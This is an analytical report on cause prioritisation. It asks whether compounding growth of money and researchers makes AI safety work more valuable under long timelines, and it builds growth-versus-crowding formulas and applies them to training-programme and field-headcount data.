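# Does compounding growth make AI safety work more valuable if transformative AI is far off?

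## What the argument claims

AI safety is the work of keeping very capable AI systems from causing a catastrophe. It includes technical research, policy, and recruiting and training people to do either. Nobody knows how many years remain before that work must have succeeded. Estimates of that number are called timelines, and they differ by decades among people in the field. This makes it hard to decide how to commit a grant or a career, because a plan that makes sense over two years may be pointless over twenty, and vice versa.

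According to the argument from compounding growth, AI safety effort spent today does more good if transformative AI is far off, because the effort has more years to grow. Money earns a return, researchers train other researchers, organisations grow and help start new ones, and early findings guide later research. The argument is a reply to the common view that effort should favour scenarios where transformative AI arrives soon, and by more than the probability of early arrival alone would justify.

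Suppose a grant pays an experienced researcher to train one newcomer by the end of 2027, and each person trained this way trains another every four years, after allowing for those who leave. If the work is needed at the end of 2027, the grant has added one researcher. By the end of 2035 it has added four, and by the end of 2043 sixteen. These numbers are the grant's growth multiplier, which is how many units one unit of effort spent today has become by the time it is needed. The four-year interval is invented, but it implies growth of about 19% a year. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, gives a range of 10 to 25% for the past yearly growth of the effective altruism community, the philanthropic movement to which many of the field's funders and researchers belong.

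### Timelines, leverage and the critical period

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by taking over if it is misaligned (pursues goals its makers did not intend) or by doubling the pace of technological progress. Its arrival is hard to date, so Taylor and MacAskill built their scenarios on a narrower event, the full automation of AI research and development. This happens by the end of 2027 under short timelines, 2035 under medium timelines and 2045 under long timelines, or roughly one, nine and nineteen years from October 2026.

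The scenarios differ in length, in who is likely to build transformative AI, and in the resources the safety community has. In the short one, Forethought expects one of today's leading American companies to build transformative AI in a world much like the present, with a safety community that has plenty of money but too little time to spend it well. By 2035, the United States probably still leads, but China may have overtaken it, and today's leading companies may have fallen behind. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and the people who now work on safety have had almost two more decades to learn and accumulate resources.

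Leverage is the expected good a unit of effort does if a particular timeline is correct. Choosing which timeline to aim at means multiplying its leverage by its probability. Someone who thinks the 2027 scenario is half as likely as the 2035 scenario, but could do three times as much good in it, has one and a half times as much reason to aim at 2027. Leverage also depends on the kind of work. Outreach to school pupils can achieve very little by the end of 2027 but may achieve a good deal by 2045, while a detailed plan for using existing safety techniques is worth most if it is needed soon.

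The argument concerns two kinds of good. Takeover impact is good done by lowering the risk that AI systems take over. It equals the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future that would be saved. Trajectory impact is good done by improving the future if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. It equals the size of the improvement multiplied by the probability that humanity survives to benefit from it.

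The critical period is the time around the arrival of transformative AI when accumulated resources affect the outcome. It may not coincide with the date when AI research becomes fully automated. Multiplier's *Timelines to what*, a post in a newsletter from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, treats the period as a series of important decisions spread over time, some of which may already have passed. The post reports rough estimates from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by about March 2031, but he places only 15% of the total importance of decisions before 2029 and 40% after 2036. If he is right, effort has more time to compound than the automation date alone would suggest, which somewhat strengthens the compounding argument even for people who expect automation soon.

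### The case for leaning short

The compounding argument responds to a case for prioritising early AI arrival that rests on neglect, danger and predictability. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so each of them will have done a larger share of the work. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) points out that many people will be able to deal with late risks, but only those already aware of the problem can deal with early ones. Early arrival also looks more dangerous. Forethought expects progress beyond human level to be faster on short timelines, which would give institutions less warning and leave less room for safety methods that use weaker, trusted models to check stronger ones. The near future is also easier to predict. As Multiplier summarises Greenblatt, people planning for an early arrival probably know which companies, techniques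 and political leaders they will have to deal with. The post illustrates the combined effect by weighting the years before 2029 three times as heavily as 2029 to 2036, and the years after 2036 a third as heavily as 2029 to 2036. This raises Greenblatt's 15% for the years before 2029 to about 44%. The post says these weights may be totally wrong, and they come from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, so they show how large such a correction can be but are poor evidence of its true size.

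### Three claims under one name

People who appeal to compounding growth often run three claims together:

- the total-resources claim: if timelines are long, more money, people and knowledge in total will be devoted to AI safety by the critical period;
- the growth claim: if timelines are long, a unit of effort spent today will itself have become more units by the critical period;
- the leverage claim: if timelines are long, that unit changes the outcome more.

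Of the three claims, only the leverage claim is a reason to shift effort toward long timelines, and it can be false even if the other two are true.

Growth in total resources does not imply growth in each unit, because the total can rise for reasons unrelated to anything a present-day donor did. Forethought expects governments, philanthropists and other institutions to notice the risk of takeover and raise their spending over time, and a grant made in 2026 might have no part in that increase. The newcomer it trained may have left for another career, or the paper it funded may concern a kind of model that nobody uses any more. The field could then be sixteen times larger while the grant's contribution has fallen to zero. An endowment can also double while the field around it shrinks.

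The range of 10 to 25% a year shows how easily growth in total resources can be confused with growth caused by earlier resources. Taylor and MacAskill offer the range in support of the idea that resources compound. A footnote in the forum copy of their note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, traces it to estimates of how many people belonged to the community and how many dollars donors had committed. Those totals include people who would have joined without any recruiting and donors whose fortunes rose for unrelated reasons. To support the claim that resources compound, one would need to know how many of the later people and dollars exist because of a particular earlier person or dollar, which can't be determined from the totals.

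The step from the growth of a unit to leverage fails for a different reason. Leverage depends on how fast the unit grows compared with everyone else's resources, and on how steeply crowding cuts the value of an addition. In the mentor example, suppose that 1,000 people work on the problem at the end of 2027 (a figure chosen for easy arithmetic) and that the value of one more person halves whenever the total doubles. If the field doubles every four years, as the mentor's line of trainees does, it has 4,000 people at the end of 2035. Four extra people are then worth exactly what one was worth in 2027, so leverage has not changed even though the one has become four. If the field doubles every two years, it has 16,000 people, and the four are worth a quarter of what the one was. The four are worth more than the one only if the field grows more slowly than the mentor's line. If it doubles every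 eight years, for instance, they are worth twice as much.

Cotton-Barratt reached the same result in general form. He assumed that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of all the work done on it, so every doubling of the total adds the same amount to the chance. He also assumed that work leads to more work, so adding 1% to the total so far keeps it 1% higher at every later date. The benefit of the boost then doesn't depend on when the solution is needed, because growth in the added work offsets the falling value of each unit of work. This holds even though he deliberately tilted the model toward late arrival by assuming exponential growth that never levels off before the deadline.

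Cotton-Barratt's worked numbers favour the later scenario only because they include the probability of each scenario. Using median guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he found that when only growth counts, work on AI arriving in 20 to 70 years was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on AI arriving within 20. But his colleagues thought early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely as later arrival. Without the probabilities, the same guesses favour the early scenario by three to one, because his colleagues thought about three times as much work had already gone into the later problem, so a new unit of work was a smaller addition to it. The five guesses for this ratio of past work ranged from one to ten, and none gave the later scenario higher leverage. They were made eleven years ago, before the field reached its present size. The cancellation does not depend on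 these guesses, but it does depend on logarithmic returns, and Cotton-Barratt warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the conclusions substantially.

The leverage claim can also be true without any compounding. In an appendix, Taylor and MacAskill each estimate the value of a future without AI takeover. Both find it higher if AI research is automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, by 29% on Taylor's figures and 54% on MacAskill's. A given reduction in takeover risk would then do more good in the 2035 scenario even if today's effort never grew. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have given the higher value to short timelines. This consideration is separate from growth, so also treating it as support for compounding would count it twice.

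### Who has made the argument

The idea goes back at least to *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Ord. He asked which kinds of work on existential risks, those that could destroy humanity's long-term prospects, should be done early and which should be done late. He thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of labour later, until the people easiest to reach have joined and growth levels off. He also described a problem he called nearsightedness, which is that specific research done now is more likely to address the wrong thing the further off a threat is. This is less of a problem for money, influence and advocates because people can redirect them. But Ord was planning for a single period of some 25 to 35 years and did not compare a world where AI comes early with one where it comes late. A reader did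 so the next day, commenting that if AI might arrive in either 10 or 50 years, a researcher's share of the total work may well be larger in the 10-year case. Cotton-Barratt's models followed in 2015 and combined growth and crowding in one calculation.

In November 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, writing as kokotajlod (2020), asked readers of two online forums what, besides probability, should make them give more weight to short or long timelines. In the thread, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, one participant said that growing savings, salaries and communities favoured long timelines, but only weakly, because the participant did not think money was the bottleneck. Another argued that a community that invests heavily in knowledge should have a growing advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that the community would gain knowledge, wealth and members, but denied that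 this would raise its leverage. He thought power over AI would shift away from the United States, and from OpenAI and DeepMind to larger companies and governments where the community had few contacts. The second participant replied that a small group's influence need not follow its country's, and that anyone who discounts the future for such losses must weigh that discount against a rate of return. More than five years later Forethought still described the safety community as closely connected to the leading AI projects, so the shift was slower than Kokotajlo's reply might suggest. But Taylor and MacAskill also expect this shift if timelines are long.

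In later forum discussions, people asked whether early field-building (work that increases the supply of capable people and organisations) might compound enough to overturn the rule of acting as if timelines are short. A 2023 list of considerations counted compound returns in favour of focusing on long timelines, but leaned towards short ones overall. The Forethought note of January 2026 gave compounding more prominence, listing it as the first reason to expect larger reductions in takeover risk when there is more time. It weighed this against the crowding of the field, and reached different verdicts for different goals and for people and money. Ord later insisted on planning over a whole distribution of dates, an idea that Multiplier takes up. This affects the case for compounding because late dates, where the multiplier is largest, raise the average. For example, equal odds on multipliers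 of one, four and sixteen give an average of seven, compared with four at the middle date.

In *What timelines to act on* (2026), Delaney agrees with Ord about broad timelines and lists movement building among the kinds of work whose benefits come only after exponential growth. He finds the reasons for acting on short timelines a bit stronger, partly because plans for long ones can often wait, and suggests focusing on the date by which transformative AI has about a 30% chance of arriving. Neither he nor Forethought calculates how fast a unit of effort would have to grow to make up for the crowding.

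## Calculating the value of a unit of effort in short and long timelines

The missing calculation requires three numbers: how fast a unit of effort grows, how fast the field around it grows, and how much value an extra unit loses as the field gets larger. The version below is this report's own simplification. It generalises Cotton-Barratt's 2015 growth model and his companion model of direct work, in which today's effort has no effect on how much others do later. Most real grants probably fall between the two, and the reader can choose where. The calculation assumes that every rate stays constant, which can't hold forever in any field.

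### How many units one unit becomes

The own growth rate, g, is the yearly growth of whatever today's unit produced, after ordinary losses such as people leaving. One unit becomes 1 + g units after a year, and each of those grows in turn, so the growth multiplier after T years is (1 + g)^T. Counting from the end of 2026, T is 1 for short timelines, 9 for medium and 19 for long.

| Own growth rate | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
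| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.36 | 6.12 |
| 15% | 1.15 | 3.52 | 14.2 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 7.45 | 69.4 |

The growth rate g makes little difference to the number of units by the end of 2027, but by the end of 2045 the highest rate gives eleven times as many as the lowest. Anyone relying on growth over those nineteen years therefore needs an estimate of g that is accurate to within a few percentage points throughout. If the unit is a dollar, g should be the return after adjusting for rising costs of whatever the dollar will eventually buy. For a research funder, those costs are mostly salaries.

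The multiplier measures the stock that exists when the critical period arrives. This is the right quantity for savings, which do nothing until someone spends them, and for people who must be available to respond at the time. For research, it often makes more sense to add up the work done along the way. Suppose the unit of effort is a new researcher who does one unit of work in 2027, and her yearly output, including that of people she trains, grows by 15% a year. Her total after T years is 1 + 1.15 + 1.15^2 + … + 1.15^(T−1) = (1.15^T − 1) / 0.15, which is 1 unit by the end of 2027, about 17 by the end of 2035 and about 88 by the end of 2045.

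These sums are much larger than the stocks in the table, but they count only if the early work is still useful at the end. Over half of the 88 units come from the last five years, so most of the total remains even if the oldest results go out of date. Someone also has to pay for the later years of work, with money that could have bought something else.

### How crowding lowers the value of a unit

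The field growth rate, G, is the yearly growth of all resources devoted to the problem, whoever supplies them. The crowding exponent, k, determines how quickly the value of one more unit falls as that total grows. If the total is R, one more unit is worth an amount proportional to R^(−k). At k = 0, the total doesn't affect the value of one more unit. At k = 1, doubling the total halves that value, and at k = 0.5 the total has to quadruple to halve it.

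The usual choice is k = 1, which follows from the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt assumed. Going from 1,000 people to 2,000 then achieves as much as going from 100 to 200, so each extra person achieves a tenth as much. He assumed logarithmic returns because he didn't know how hard the problem is. Someone who can't say whether a solution needs a hundred researcher-years or a hundred thousand should think each doubling of effort is about equally likely to reach it.

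In an essay on the theory behind logarithmic returns, Cotton-Barratt reached a similar result for whole fields of research. He imagined a field with many separate problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude and is unrelated to their benefits. If people solve the easiest problems first, each further batch of equal benefit takes a multiple of the effort the last one took, so each doubling of effort again adds roughly the same benefit.

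Cotton-Barratt also tried a version in which people can't tell which problems are easy, so they work on all of them at once. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, raising total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of a further unit by a factor of only 1.4, which corresponds to a k of about 0.5. With 200 such problems, the factor was 1.9 and k was about 0.9. k was lower with 100 problems because the model ran short of them, which concentrated effort on those that remained. He doubted that this happens often, since growing fields tend to find new questions.

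In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt notes that the United States has approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate even though spending rose exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce that pattern, though he accepts that other causes may contribute. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields and a square-root relation in new ones. Square-root returns imply k = 0.5.

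AI safety is a fairly new field, so this is some reason, though a weak one, to take values of k below 1 seriously. Cotton-Barratt was unsure whether a count of first-rate contributors measures progress, and the examples of drugs and eminent scientists don't much resemble a problem that has to be solved by a deadline. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, no single value of k describes it.

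Different resources may also need different values of k. Forethought suggests that on longer timelines donors might be able to hire AI systems to do safety research, with as many equally skilled workers as they could pay for. The value of an extra dollar would then fall slowly as total spending rose. The value of an extra hour of an experienced researcher's time might fall at a quite different rate as more such hours were added.

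### The test for compounding

After T years the unit has become (1 + g)^T units, and the field has grown from R to R(1 + G)^T. Multiplying the number of units by the value of each gives the unit's leverage, as far as growth and crowding determine it. To compare two worlds, divide the leverage in the later one by the leverage in the earlier one. The starting total R cancels, as do the years that both worlds share. If the later world comes D years after the earlier one, this leaves

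leverage in the later world ÷ leverage in the earlier world = [(1 + g) / (1 + G)^k]^D

The result is above 1, and compounding favours the later world, only if the part in square brackets is above 1. Taking logarithms turns this into a test:

ln(1 + g) > k × ln(1 + G)

For modest growth rates, this is roughly the same as asking whether g is larger than k times G. The unit has to grow faster than the field if k = 1, but only at a little under half the field's rate if k = 0.5.

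The test does not depend on D. If the rates stay constant, a unit that fails the test loses more leverage the longer AI takes to arrive. Even nineteen years of compounding growth would not make up the loss, because crowding compounds over the same period.

Cotton-Barratt's two models are special cases of this formula, both with k = 1. His model of direct work has g = 0. The median guess among the researchers he asked was that the later problem would receive ten times as many resources in total, which cuts the leverage of a unit of effort to a tenth. They also guessed that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem as to the later one, so a unit has a fifteenth of the leverage in the later world. His model of growth has g = G, which makes the formula equal to 1 whatever the date. He thought the truth was probably somewhere between the two models.

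### Three worked cases

The cases below compare 2035 and 2045 with 2027, so D is 8 or 18. A figure of 0.51 means a unit of effort spent today does about half as much good if AI research becomes fully automated at the later date as it does if that happens in 2027.

| Case | g | G | k | 2035 against 2027 | 2045 against 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outpaced grant | 15% | 25% | 1 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
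| Roomy field | 15% | 25% | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| Exceptional grant | 30% | 25% | 1 | 1.37 | 2.03 |

The outpaced grant produces results that grow at 15% a year, while new donors, companies and governments expand the field at 25%. Between 2027 and 2035, each unit becomes 3.1 units and the field becomes 6.0 times as large. Each unit is then worth about a sixth of what a unit was worth in 2027, so the 3.1 units together are worth 0.51 of the original. By 2045, there are 12.4 units in a field 56 times as large as in 2027, and together they are worth 0.22 of the original, a loss of more than three quarters.

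In the roomy field, the grant and the field grow as before, but crowding is weaker. A field six times as large cuts the value of a unit by the square root of six, about 2.4, so 3.1 units are worth 1.25. This might describe a young field with many untouched problems, or money when the opportunities to spend it well expand quickly. Changing only k has reversed the answer. With growth of 15% for the grant and 25% for the field, the answer changes at a k of about 0.63. The available evidence on k is not enough to tell whether AI safety is above or below that value.

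The exceptional grant outgrows its field despite strong crowding. It might pay for a training programme when few exist, and graduates of that programme might start others. If the grant grew at 30% a year and the field at 25%, the grant's share of the field would double in about eighteen years, which is quite possible if that share starts tiny.

Most grants can't be exceptional in this sense. Next year's field consists of what this year's resources grow into, plus whatever arrives from outside. If every later unit is credited to only one source, the average own growth rate can't exceed the field growth rate, and it is lower whenever resources arrive from outside. So at k = 1, an average unit at best keeps its leverage as timelines lengthen. Claiming more for a particular grant requires a reason to think it will grow faster than the field's other resources, and fast growth in the field as a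 whole isn't such a reason. At k = 0.5 and field growth of 25%, the required rate falls to about 12%. An average unit would reach it if roughly half of the field's growth came from resources already in the field.

All three cases count stocks, so they can mislead about a recruit whose value lies in accumulated work. The new researcher's total, for example, reached 1, 17 and 88 units. If the field has grown at 25% a year for long enough that its accumulated work also grows at that rate, then at k = 1 her leverage is 2.8 times its 2027 level in 2035 and 1.6 times its 2027 level in 2045, even though the same growth rates reduced the leverage of the outpaced grant.

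Part of this gain comes from having more years to work rather than from compounding. A newcomer can do only one year of work by the end of 2027 but nine by the end of 2035. If her output never grew, the figures would still be 1.5 for 2035, but only 0.34 for 2045. The accumulated sum can help a funder decide whether to recruit her, provided the funder subtracts the cost of her later years. It doesn't help the newcomer decide what to work on in 2027, because whichever timeline she aims at now, her work in 2030 can only matter if the critical period hasn't ended by then.

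### Adding losses, uncertain rates and probabilities

The own growth rate already includes gradual losses, but everything the unit produced could also disappear at once, for instance because an organisation collapses or a scandal discredits a movement. If the chance of this is h each year, the expected number of units after T years is (1 + g)^T × (1 − h)^T, and the part in square brackets gains an extra factor of (1 − h). Forethought describes the same adjustment when it says that the risks of a movement fizzling out or drifting in its values can be "priced into" its growth rate.

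The adjustment can be large. With a 3% yearly chance of total loss, a grant's results have only a 58% chance of lasting from 2027 to 2045. The exceptional grant's advantage shrinks from 1.37 to 1.07 in 2035 and from 2.03 to 1.17 in 2045. At a 4% yearly chance, the advantage disappears. The adjustment is needed if g was estimated from organisations that still exist, because that estimate leaves out the failures. An estimate based on every organisation that started already includes them, so it doesn't need adjusting.

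The value of a unit also depends on whether the rest of the field suffers the same loss. At k = 1, a unit that survives while the field loses 90% of its resources becomes ten times as valuable. Savings that would survive a collapse of the field are therefore worth more than an equal expected amount that would be lost in the collapse.

Uncertainty about field growth can change the answer even more than the risk of loss. Cotton-Barratt points out that estimates should average one divided by total resources, because crowding acts through that fraction. Suppose field growth is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, and own growth is 15% either way. At k = 1, average leverage in 2045 is then 1.13 times that in 2027, compared with 0.22 times if field growth is fixed at the 25% midpoint. Nearly all of the average comes from the slow-growth case, in which extra units remain scarce. But if the field grows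 slowly, the grant's own results probably will too. With own growth of 5% in the slow field and 25% in the fast one, the average falls to 0.28. Estimates that use a range for field growth should therefore state the own growth assumed at each end.

The calculation can include other differences between worlds as further factors. For work on takeover risk, one such factor is the value of a future without takeover. Taylor and MacAskill both estimate that this value is higher for 2035 than for 2027, which raises the outpaced grant's 0.51 to between 0.66 and 0.79. For 2045, Taylor's estimate is considerably lower than for 2027 and reduces the grant's 0.22 to 0.15, while MacAskill's is slightly lower and leaves it at about 0.22.

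The last step is multiplying the grant's leverage in each of the three scenarios by that scenario's probability and adding the results, which gives the grant's expected good. Ord's *broad timelines* (2026) reports a forecast by Kokotajlo that roughly fits the three scenarios, with a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current American presidential term, 48% during the next two terms and 24% later. Treating these as the chances of short, medium and long timelines is crude, partly because the forecast is about AI that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, which may not arrive at the same time as the automation of AI research.

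With these chances, the outpaced grant's products are 0.28, 0.25 and 0.05, so short timelines account for 48% of its expected good, well above their 28% probability. For the exceptional grant, the products are 0.28, 0.66 and 0.49, and short timelines account for 20% of the expected good.

Ord is less confident that transformative AI will arrive early. He gives about a one-in-five chance that it comes within five years, and in an interview with Wiblin (2026) he kept his median at 2038. If we split his forecast into 20% for the short scenario, 30% for the medium and 50% for the long, even the outpaced grant does 57% of its expected good in the medium and long scenarios, despite its lower leverage there.

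The choice between projects depends on the sum of their expected value across scenarios, not on each scenario's share of it. Using Kokotajlo's probabilities, the outpaced grant scores 0.58 and the exceptional one 1.42, where 1 is the good either would do if short timelines were certain. A rival project that does twice as much good in the short scenario and none in the others would score 0.56, about the same as the outpaced grant and far less than the exceptional one.

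### Common errors

Errors in this calculation usually come from using the wrong growth rate or counting the wrong thing, and they are larger for longer timelines.

The easiest mistake is to use the whole field's growth rate as one's own, because people publish totals. In the roomy field, replacing 15% with 25% raises the result for 2035 from 1.25 to 2.4 and the result for 2045 from 1.66 to 7.5. At k = 1 the mistake is harder to spot, because the formula then equals exactly 1, which looks like a cautious finding that timelines don't matter. The correct figure for the outpaced grant in 2045 is 0.22.

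A related error is crediting today's unit with growth that would have happened anyway. In the earlier example, a mentor's line of trainees doubled every four years. If the first trainee would never have entered the field without the mentor, but half of the people trained after that would have found another way in, the line adds 2.25 people by the end of 2035 and about five by the end of 2043, not four and sixteen. Its true growth rate is 11% a year instead of 19%. The same applies to research. Cotton-Barratt notes that research nobody does now will probably be done later, so the value of doing it early depends on how much further ahead it puts the field at each future date.

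This error is easy to make with success stories. Ord illustrates compounding growth with Giving What We Can, an organisation for people who pledge part of their income to charity, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates its impact at thousands of times what he would have achieved alone. Treating the membership as one founder's growth multiplier would imply growth of about 72% a year. But some members would have given anyway, and other people have also put effort into the organisation since. Ord does not claim a growth rate of 72%, and his example does show that very large multipliers can occur. But because it was chosen for its success, a funder can't use it to predict how well the next organisation will do.

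People also count total resources as leverage, but crowding makes each additional unit of effort worth less as the total rises. For trajectory impact, other people's work against takeover should be counted separately from their work on the trajectory itself. The former makes an additional unit of trajectory work more valuable by raising the chance that humanity survives to benefit from a better future, while the latter makes it less valuable through crowding.

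## Estimating how fast money and people grow

An investor can estimate g, the growth rate of her own resources, from market returns, but there is no equivalent market rate for people. A researcher makes the field grow only if she brings in someone who would otherwise have stayed out and who stays long enough to do useful work. There is little evidence on how often this happens, and most published growth rates are estimates of G, the growth rate of everyone's resources combined.

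### How delays and departures slow the growth of people

Suppose a newcomer has to work for some years before she can mentor anyone. After that, she brings in one new person every two years, counting only people who would not have entered the field without her. In any year, everyone has the same chance of leaving. These numbers are invented, but real ones would interact in the same way.

Call the delay L years, the yearly chance of leaving d, and the number of recruits per mentor per year m, so here m = 0.5. Once the group has settled into steady growth, its growth rate satisfies

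1 + g = (1 − d) + m × [(1 − d) / (1 + g)]^L

The first term is the people who stay, and the second is the recruits. The second is smaller than m because only some people are experienced enough to mentor. L years ago the group was smaller by a factor of (1 + g)^L, and only a fraction (1 − d)^L of its members at that time remain. Since g appears on both sides, we have to find it by trial and error.

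| Years before mentoring | 5% leave each year | 10% leave each year | 20% leave each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31% | 26% | 15% |
| 3 | 20% | 14% | 3% |
| 5 | 15% | 9% | −2% |

With no delay and 10% leaving each year, growth would be 40%. A three-year delay cuts that to 14%, even though each mentor is as productive as before. Raising the dropout rate from 10% to 20% lowers growth by about eleven percentage points in every row, which is enough to make the group shrink if the delay is five years.

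These long-run rates overstate the growth that comes from a new recruit, who trains nobody for her first three years and may leave during that time. The next table shows the expected number of people in the field because of one recruit, including herself, starting from the end of 2026. It assumes a three-year delay before recruits train others and that 10% of people leave each year.

| Starting with | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
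| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A newcomer | 0.9 | 2.0 | 7.8 |
| An experienced mentor | 1.4 | 4.2 | 16 |
| One unit growing steadily at 14% | 1.1 | 3.3 | 13 |

On these assumptions, persuading a mentor not to quit is worth about twice as much by 2035 as recruiting a newcomer. The newcomer's own figures grow by a factor of 2.3 between 2027 and 2035. If the field grows by 25% a year over the same period, her leverage in 2035 is 0.38 times its 2027 level when the crowding exponent, k, is 1, and 0.93 times when k is 0.5. Like the calculation for the outpaced grant, this one counts only the people available in 2035 and leaves out the work they did before then.

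### What training programmes report

Training programmes offer some clues about the real values. The best documented is MATS, a twelve-week fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with established ones. In an analysis of its admissions and alumni, MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants, about 120 offers and roughly 100 mentors for its summer 2026 cohort. That is about eighteen applicants per place, and barely more than one fellow per mentor. A grant would probably add few researchers to the field by attracting more applicants, but it might add quite a lot by bringing in more mentors.

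The programme has taken 446 fellows over four years, and about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, according to its recruitment notice, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. The 80% is a snapshot of people who finished at different times, so it doesn't give a yearly dropout rate. If all of them entered the field and the average alumnus finished two years ago, about 11% leave each year. If a fifth never entered and nobody has left since, the yearly rate is zero. In the example with a three-year delay, growth would be 13% in the first case and 25% in the second, though in the second a mentor would have to train more fellows to produce the same number of recruits who stay.

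The results of a late 2025 alumni survey look even better. Pooling the cohorts in MATS's table, about 95% of 106 respondents worked at an AI safety organisation, and the share was only slightly lower in the oldest cohorts. But the survey probably overstates how many people stay, because those who have left the field have the least reason to answer, and MATS warns of a strong bias toward engaged alumni. MATS's written summary also gives a lower range (50 to 80% or more) than its table.

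The survey also asked respondents what they had gained from the programme. They most often mentioned research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). New skills add to what the field can do, but a better résumé may only decide which of two capable applicants gets a job, which leaves the field no larger. Nobody has measured how much of the benefit is of each kind, so a funder can't use the 80% placement rate to work out how many researchers the programme added.

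The delay before people can mentor is probably closer to three or five years than to one. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, an earlier survey of the programme's first cohorts, 49% of respondents were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. A bachelor's degree was the highest qualification for 40% of respondents, and one said they were in the first year of graduate school. Most people at that stage can't yet supervise others.

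Adding up graduates across programmes would overstate recruitment, because some people attend several. Christopher Clay looked up more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship. By one estimate from spring 2026, AI safety research fellowships will graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people this year. If 80% of them were new to the field and stayed, the field would more than double in a year. That seems very unlikely, so I would not apply MATS's placement rate to the other fellowships.

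### Counting the people in the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed count of AI safety organisations and their staff. McAleese listed the organisations he could find, with their founding dates, and estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each, where two half-time researchers count as one FTE. He based the estimates on staff pages, LinkedIn and publications, and calls each one an intuitive guess.

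In September 2025 he estimated that there were about 600 technical FTEs and 500 non-technical ones, who work in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy. The curves he fitted to the totals for 2010 to 2025 give annual growth of 21% for technical FTEs, 24% for technical organisations, and about 30% for both non-technical FTEs and non-technical organisations.

His earlier count, from 2022, had 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years is growth of 40% a year, well above any of the fitted rates. Most of the gap comes from changes in the data. In his 2025 data, the organisations that already existed in 2022 had about 680 FTEs that year, compared with the 400 he counted at the time. From 680, growth to 2025 is only about 17% a year.

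Part of the difference between 400 and 680 comes from organisations that the older lists left out. Another part comes from a shortcut in the 2025 dataset, which gives each organisation its current size in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 technical safety FTEs in 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people then worked on existential risk from AI, compared with about 50 in McAleese's data, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Inflating the early years makes growth look slower. His 21% growth rate measures how fast people founded organisations and misses most of the hiring they did afterwards. In his 2022 model, each organisation grew linearly to its current size, and the growth rate was 28%.

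About 70% of the difference is in non-technical work, where it's harder to say who belongs to the field. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that studies AI ethics and policy broadly, had about 4 people in the 2022 count and has 25 in the 2025 one. One of its staff commented that perhaps a quarter of those 25 work on anything specific to transformative AI. But the 2022 count also included about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees outside the listed organisations, and the 2025 lists include hardly anyone like that, which makes the measured growth smaller.

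So for the years since 2022, 17% is probably too low and 40% too high. The worked cases use 25% for G, which lies between them, but the data can't show that 25% is better than 20% or 30%. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026.

An academic at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley made the more basic criticism that McAleese counted the staff of safety organisations, when many people do safety work elsewhere. He also estimated that his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, while McAleese's list gives it 10. McAleese accepted the criticism and acknowledged that large AI companies may also have many people who work on safety some of the time, none of whom he counts.

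Leaving people out doesn't bias the fitted growth rate if the list misses the same share of the field every year. But safety work has probably spread quickly among academics and company staff outside safety organisations, in which case the true G is higher than the fitted one. One reader thought the number of researchers advancing AI capabilities was growing faster still, by 30 to 40% a year.

The 30% growth rate for non-technical work has a different problem. McAleese found that a straight line fits those data well, and a straight line has no constant percentage growth rate. His lists imply an increase of about 65 non-technical FTEs a year between 2022 and 2025. Adding 65 people is 13% growth from a base of 489, but less than 6% once the total passes 1,100. By 2035, there would be about 1,140 non-technical FTEs if the straight line continues, or about 6,700 at 30% growth a year. For someone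 judging a policy grant over nine or more years, the choice of curve matters far more than any error in the headcount, and fifteen years of approximate data aren't enough to determine which curve is right.

His tables also give some idea of how much growth came from outside. Three government bodies that began work in 2023 or 2024 (the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) account for 135 FTEs, about a third of the increase since 2022 within the 2025 lists. Without them, growth over the period falls from 17% to 12% a year. Some of the 135 FTEs can be credited to earlier advocacy, which may have helped create these bodies, but not to a grant that trained an interpretability researcher (someone who studies the inner workings of AI models).

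MATS illustrates the same difficulty on the private side. If 80% of its 446 fellows work in the field, that is about 360 people, a third of McAleese's total. Many of them would have entered the field without MATS. But if even a quarter would not have, MATS added about 90 researchers in four years, which is a lot for a field this size.

### How much money the community had

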